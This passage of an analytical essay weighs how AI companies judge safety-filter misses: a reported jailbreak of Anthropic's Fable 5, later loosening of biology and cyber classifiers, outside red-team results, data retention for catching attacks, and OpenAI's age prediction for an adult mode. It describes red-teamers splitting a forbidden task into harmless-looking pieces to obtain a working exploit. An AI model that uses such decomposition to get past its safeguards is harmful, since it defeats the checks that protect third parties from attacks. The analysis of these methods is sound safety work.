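Anthropic replied that several weaker models it tested, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the same demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. D − d in the formula is therefore close to zero, so the bypass adds almost no harm however often it works.

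This is a good reply about what the Amazon researchers obtained, but a weaker defence of the filter. Someone who finds and reports a gap hasn't shown how far it extends, and a government deciding within days might reasonably worry about what a determined attacker would get from the same method. Anthropic, which had the most to gain from restoring access, says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set its Mythos models apart. It also says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

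The episode also shows that Anthropic could truthfully report finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of testing even though narrower ways past the filter existed.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This shows that Anthropic fixed the known problem, but the figure doesn't measure the miss rate of the filter as a whole, because Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise that technique. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

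The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after 19 days. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have shut out a French hospital but not an American attacker.

Anthropic argues that companies and governments need an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale with four criteria, which fit the formula fairly well:

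| Criterion | What it affects in the formula |
|---|---|
| How far the jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools | The added damage, D − d |
| How many different harmful tasks it works for | The number of attempts it helps, and their damage |
| How much work it takes to turn into an attack | The share of attempts that succeed |
| How easy it is to find | The number of people who try it |

If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion of this scale. The scale would have given both sides the same questions to answer, but it wouldn't have settled the argument, because someone would still have had to decide which score justifies shutting off a model.

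### The biology filter

Fable 5 launched with a filter that blocked almost all biology requests. On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the filter so that the model could help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study for a class. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology fallbacks, in which a less capable model handles the request, by about 85% in testing. Requests on subjects such as virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to Opus 5.

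Starting with a very broad filter was a sensible way to open access to the model. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months, even for people who never ask about biology.

The 85% figure, however, measures how often the filter fires and not how many harmful requests it misses. Suppose the filter used to block 100,000 biology requests a month, of which 100 were harmful, and now blocks 15,000, an 85% reduction. If all 100 harmful requests are among the 15,000, the update has not reduced safety. If only 50 are, another 50 get through each month.

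Anthropic does not give a miss rate for the classifier. It says only that it verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use requests could serve good or bad purposes). "Generally" could mean a miss rate of 1% or 20%.

OpenAI reported more usefully in November on a different classifier, which finds images of child sexual abuse. In early testing, it flagged 48% fewer images but detected the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. The unchanged number of detections shows that the drop in flags didn't come from missing more abusive images.

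Anthropic has a reason to be less open about biology, since a detailed list of what its filter misses would help an attacker. But it could publish an overall rate, or let outside experts measure the rate and confirm that it hasn't risen. Knowing the rate matters more for biology than for the Amazon bypass. Anthropic found in its own assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere, so here D − d may be very large.

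### Finding vulnerabilities

On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and let everyone use it to search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which most people receive software. Anthropic argues in its *System Card* (2026) that searching source code favours defenders because they usually have the code, while attackers more often work without it.

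This is true of a bank's private software, but not of open-source software, whose code anyone can read. An attacker who uses Fable 5.1 to find a flaw in a popular open-source library is now making a permitted request. After such a change, harm can rise while the filter's measured miss rate stays the same, because requests that used to count as misses no longer do.

Anthropic published much more about misses this time. On a set of harmful cyber requests, Fable 5.1's classifiers got the top score for the share of requests they flagged. Anthropic also tested the model against an automated attacker that could make 400 calls to it, see when the classifier blocked it, and go back to try another approach. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacker about as well as Fable 5 had.

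Three outside teams also tested the safeguards:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan, code tasks | 24 scenarios | Permitted help with finding weaknesses, but no working exploits |
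| Gray Swan, questions | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use | Useful information on two dual-use questions |

In ten sessions, testers at Trajectory Labs split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, without showing Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal. They produced a working exploit in four of those sessions, although each time they needed a second, weaker model to supply the crucial parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable's help. It gave the same reply in June, but at that time it had tested the weaker models.

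A classifier that judges one conversation at a time can hardly stop this method, because every request is allowed. Making the classifier stricter would mostly block honest programmers. The developer needs a way to notice when the same person has asked for all the pieces, which was part of the reason for keeping 30 days of data.

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, loosened the filters again. In early testing, the new version blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, as Help Net Security reports. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before. Since Fable 5.1 kept the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, the two reductions in biology blocks can be multiplied for a rough total:

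0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09

The filter now blocks about a tenth as many biology requests as it did in June. The whole drop could come from a classifier that has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. But if each loosening lets through even 20% more harmful requests than the version before, four of them double the number (1.2⁴ is about 2.1), though no single step looks alarming. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has its operators track cumulative changes for this reason. It is better to compare each new Fable with the model at launch, or with no public access, than with the previous version.

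The same miss rate can also lead to more harm as the model improves. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, rediscovered 89.6% of the known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5.

### Who keeps the data

Business customers disliked the 30-day rule. Some have legal or privacy reasons for not letting a supplier store their prompts, and OpenAI introduced its own zero-retention policy in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Anthropic had warned in a report that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one.

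On 1 September, Anthropic announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers must still keep their data for 30 days, but can store it in cloud systems they control. An early version began rolling out on 23 November. Metz explains in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software occasionally scans the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds something, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but only the customer can see the data and decide what to do.

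Sending the alert to the customer should work well when a thief has stolen a bank employee's account, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It works less well when the customer is the attacker. A small company set up to carry out attacks would receive the alert about its own behaviour, while Anthropic would know that something was wrong but not what.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary arrangement under which eligible customers could use Fable with no stored data for their own internal business applications. The real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, for instance after misuse. But those classifiers are poor at catching split-up tasks, which is the gap that stored data was meant to fill. The arrangement's safety therefore depends largely on restricting it to eligible businesses.

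Neither Metz nor Anthropic's rules for these models give a figure for how many slow attacks the scans would catch, or how that compares with the number Anthropic would catch by examining the data itself. Such a figure would be hard to produce from real attacks, but Anthropic, which developed the system with more than 100 customers, could plant simulated attacks with willing customers and count the alerts.

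### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI planned to relax its ban on sexually explicit conversations by using a filter to keep minors out of them. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company could loosen its restrictions because it was confident it could exclude minors. He linked this to a principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI aimed to make the change that December.

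The filter in this plan is OpenAI's age-prediction system, which classifies users rather than requests. It estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account, when and how they use it, what they talk about, and their stated age. OpenAI began rolling it out in January 2026. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely*, adults complained that the system had classed them as minors, and they could correct the mistake by proving their age through a company called Persona.

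The system's more serious error was classifying minors as adults. The Wall Street Journal found that this happened about 12% of the time, according to The Decoder. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would let about 12 million minors into adult mode.

Not all of them would use it. If one in 20 did, that would still be 600,000 minors a week. On the other hand, the average may understate the problem, because minors who lie about their age are probably the most likely to go looking for adult content. Suppose that a fifth of minors register as adults and the system misses half of these, but only 2.5% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is

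0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.12

or 12%. If only the minors who lied want adult content, the miss rate that matters is 50%. A mistake also lasts longer than it does in a filter that checks each request, since a misjudged teenager has access to every adult conversation until the system changes its mind.

OpenAI could reduce these misses by treating more borderline users as minors and letting the adults among them prove their age. As with Fable's fallback, a false alarm would then inconvenience users rather than shut them out of the whole service. But many adults would be reluctant to hand over an identity document to have explicit conversations, so false alarms may be a bigger problem here. The miss rate would have to be below 1% for the number of misclassified minors to fall under a million.

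In January, OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan. According to NDTV, the advisers worried about minors getting access and users becoming emotionally attached to the chatbot. One warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", The Decoder reports in *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

A better age filter would address only the first worry. If explicit conversations harm some adults, even a filter that caught every minor wouldn't prevent that harm, because it would still let those adults in. To justify lifting the ban, OpenAI therefore needed evidence that the conversations were safe for adults, as well as confidence in its age checks.

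The launch slipped from December to the first quarter of 2026, and in March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the plan on hold indefinitely. Employees and investors, as well as the advisers, had objected. OpenAI said it still believed in the idea but wanted to wait for long-term research, and a spokesperson cited unresolved safety and compliance concerns and the need to avoid exposing minors. In early September, there was still no launch date and the existing restrictions remained, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

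OpenAI still uses age prediction for a safer purpose. In August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which adds protections for users the system predicts are under 18. If the system misses a teenager, that user gets the ordinary version of ChatGPT rather than an explicit one.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested this with accounts registered to adults. Over a week, its testers sent 982 prompts that suggested a teenage user, some of which stated that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated ages but did not switch the accounts to the teen version, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*.

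The 982 prompts can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because the system judges accounts and the prompts came from far fewer accounts. A week may also be too short for a system that relies partly on long-term patterns. But a user who says they are 13 is about as easy a case as the system will get. If adult mode had launched on schedule with age prediction as its only check, these accounts would presumably have had access to it.

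### Who bears the misses

When Fable's filter misses something, the resulting attack may harm someone who has never used an Anthropic product, and when age prediction fails, the victim is a child who uses ChatGPT. In both cases, the company and its adult customers benefit most from a looser filter.

The company also hears more about wrongful blocks than about misses. A biologist whom Fable refuses to help knows at once and can complain publicly. Somebody whose hospital was hacked probably won't find out which model the attacker used, and a 14-year-old who gets into adult mode is unlikely to report the error. A company that responds to complaints will therefore keep loosening its filter, even if it cares equally about both kinds of mistake. Anthropic's announcements fit this pattern. They give precise figures for the reduction in blocks but mostly general statements about misses. The September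 system card is a welcome exception.

Both companies can reverse their decisions quickly. Anthropic was able to shut off Fable 5 worldwide in June because the model runs on systems it controls or can cut off. But turning off a model doesn't undo an attack or retrieve a copy that a competitor has trained on its answers. Anthropic can also stop offering zero retention, but it can't investigate an earlier attack using data that nobody kept. OpenAI could close adult mode in a day, though if the advisers are right about emotional attachment, closing it might hurt some of the people who had come to depend on it.

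This is a reason to require more evidence before opening access than before a swap like Claude Code's, where developers can often restore what they lose.

The decisions also differed in who could stop them. Anthropic made the June release itself, after consulting the government and having outsiders test the filter. It went ahead despite the AI Security Institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak. The US government could and did overrule Anthropic, but only with a tool built for controlling exports. At OpenAI, Altman announced adult mode without telling his own staff, according to The Decoder. The advisers' unanimous vote against the plan didn't end it in January. OpenAI shelved it two months later, under added pressure from employees and investors.

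Neither company had said in advance what miss rate would be low enough. If OpenAI had promised in October 2025 not to launch until age prediction missed fewer than 1% of minors, the 12% figure would have ruled out a launch without a revolt. A published limit would also have helped Anthropic, which could have answered the government in June by pointing to a test it had passed.

Companies can also open access without relying entirely on the filter. Anthropic offers vetted organisations more permissive versions of its models through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company recently expanded. Anthropic also lets business customers use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans their code. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that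 the risk is much lower when users can receive only a particular output, such as a security alert or a repair for a vulnerability, because they have no direct access to the model and so can't steer it towards something harmful. An attacker might still submit somebody else's open-source code, but they would get a list of flaws and repairs and would have to turn it into an attack without Mythos's help.
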